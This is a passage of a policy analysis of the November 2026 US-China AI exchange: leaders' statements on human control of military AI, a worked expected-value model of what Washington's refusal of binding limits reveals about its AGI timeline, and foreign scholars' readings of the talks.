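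### What came of the November exchange

On 10 November Bessent told an audience in New York that the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to share good practice in testing advanced models before release, and he wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also said that the need for new kinds of risk management would grow "as SI advances", but he didn't say how fast he expected it to advance. A week later, officials still hadn't said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

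Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met for about an hour on 19 November, so at least the leaders held an exchange by the deadline. It is unclear whether officials also held a separate session of the dialogue. Bessent described the main result on CNBC the next day, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes him more fully as saying that people should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", and that SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".

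Those two standards differ because a drone that picks its own target might violate the first without counting as "major" under the second. The Chinese account is broader and vaguer. Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control", according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Read literally, Xi's words cover a civilian system that escapes its developers' control, but Bessent's do not.

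Either way, the understanding goes further than the 2024 one, which covered only nuclear weapons. But armies already use AI to choose targets, so even a president who expected no further progress would have had a reason to agree. The understanding also puts little burden on either government, because neither leader has described a way to check whether the other complies. The aggregator BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that, by Trump's account, the two men talked about superintelligence but did not go into what it means. If so, they may have been discussing different things.

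In his speech to the Asia-Pacific summit in the same city, Trump called SI the greatest technological transformation since the industrial revolution and said that Americans had just invented it, according to the news agency Interfax-Ukraine. Taken at face value, this means superintelligence already exists. He opposed any "globalist" regulation but said people had to be careful with the technology's few bad elements. The two presidents expect to meet again in Miami in December.

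### What a foreign reader can infer

An official in Seoul or Beijing might try to work out when Washington expects a decisive AI capability. Washington's talk of a race that one side will win suggests that it expects the capability soon, because there is little point in racing towards something 40 years away. Its refusal of binding limits is harder to interpret. It could mean that Washington thinks the capability is too distant to need rules yet, or that it expects the capability soon and would rather win than be restrained.

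A small calculation shows when the refusal reveals anything about dates. Let q be the probability that the capability arrives soon, V the value to the United States of having raced for it if it does, and c what binding limits would cost American companies now. Washington should accept limits only if

q × V + c < 0

Say that winning is worth 100, losing is worth −100 and an AI catastrophe is worth −1,000. If the United States has an 80 percent chance of winning when there is no catastrophe, and the chance of catastrophe is a, then

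V = (1 − a) × (0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100) − a × 1,000 = 60 − 1,060a

All these numbers are invented. If a government puts the chance of catastrophe below about 5.7 percent, V is positive and it will refuse limits whether q is 1 percent or 99 percent. If it puts the chance at 20 percent, V is −152, and with c at 10 it should accept limits if q exceeds about 7 percent. A refusal in that second case would be good evidence that the government did not expect transformative AI soon.

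Trump says publicly that the United States is far ahead and that warnings of catastrophe are foolish. If he means both, V is positive for him and foreigners can infer nothing about his timeline from his refusal. A more worried president might also refuse if he thought China would cheat, which was Vance's objection to a pause. The talk of a race isn't much better evidence, because Trump's officials also use "race" to mean competition for market share.

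Misreading these signals could do serious harm. A Chinese official who took "whoever wins" as a forecast might urge his own government to speed up, much as American commissioners called for a Manhattan Project on thin evidence that China was racing. Pakistan's defence minister gave United Nations delegates a similar warning in 2025, saying that attempts to monopolise strategic advantage would fail.

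Published foreign commentary has mostly dealt with global AI controls and US-China relations, not with when Washington expects AGI. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) contrasted American resistance to global controls with China's willingness to accept oversight within the United Nations. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told AFP in May that the talks might cover matters such as AI's effect on youth employment, and that leaving chip exports to other meetings could improve the atmosphere. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University took the Shenzhen meeting as a sign that the Republicans' election losses hadn't changed Trump's basic approach to China. He Weiwen, of a Beijing think tank, focused more on the chip rule that the Commerce Department had issued three days before the meeting, and wanted the United States to deal with the friction it had caused. These scholars were reading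 American policy for signs of how relations would go. If any Chinese or allied government has estimated when Washington expects AGI, it has not made the estimate public.
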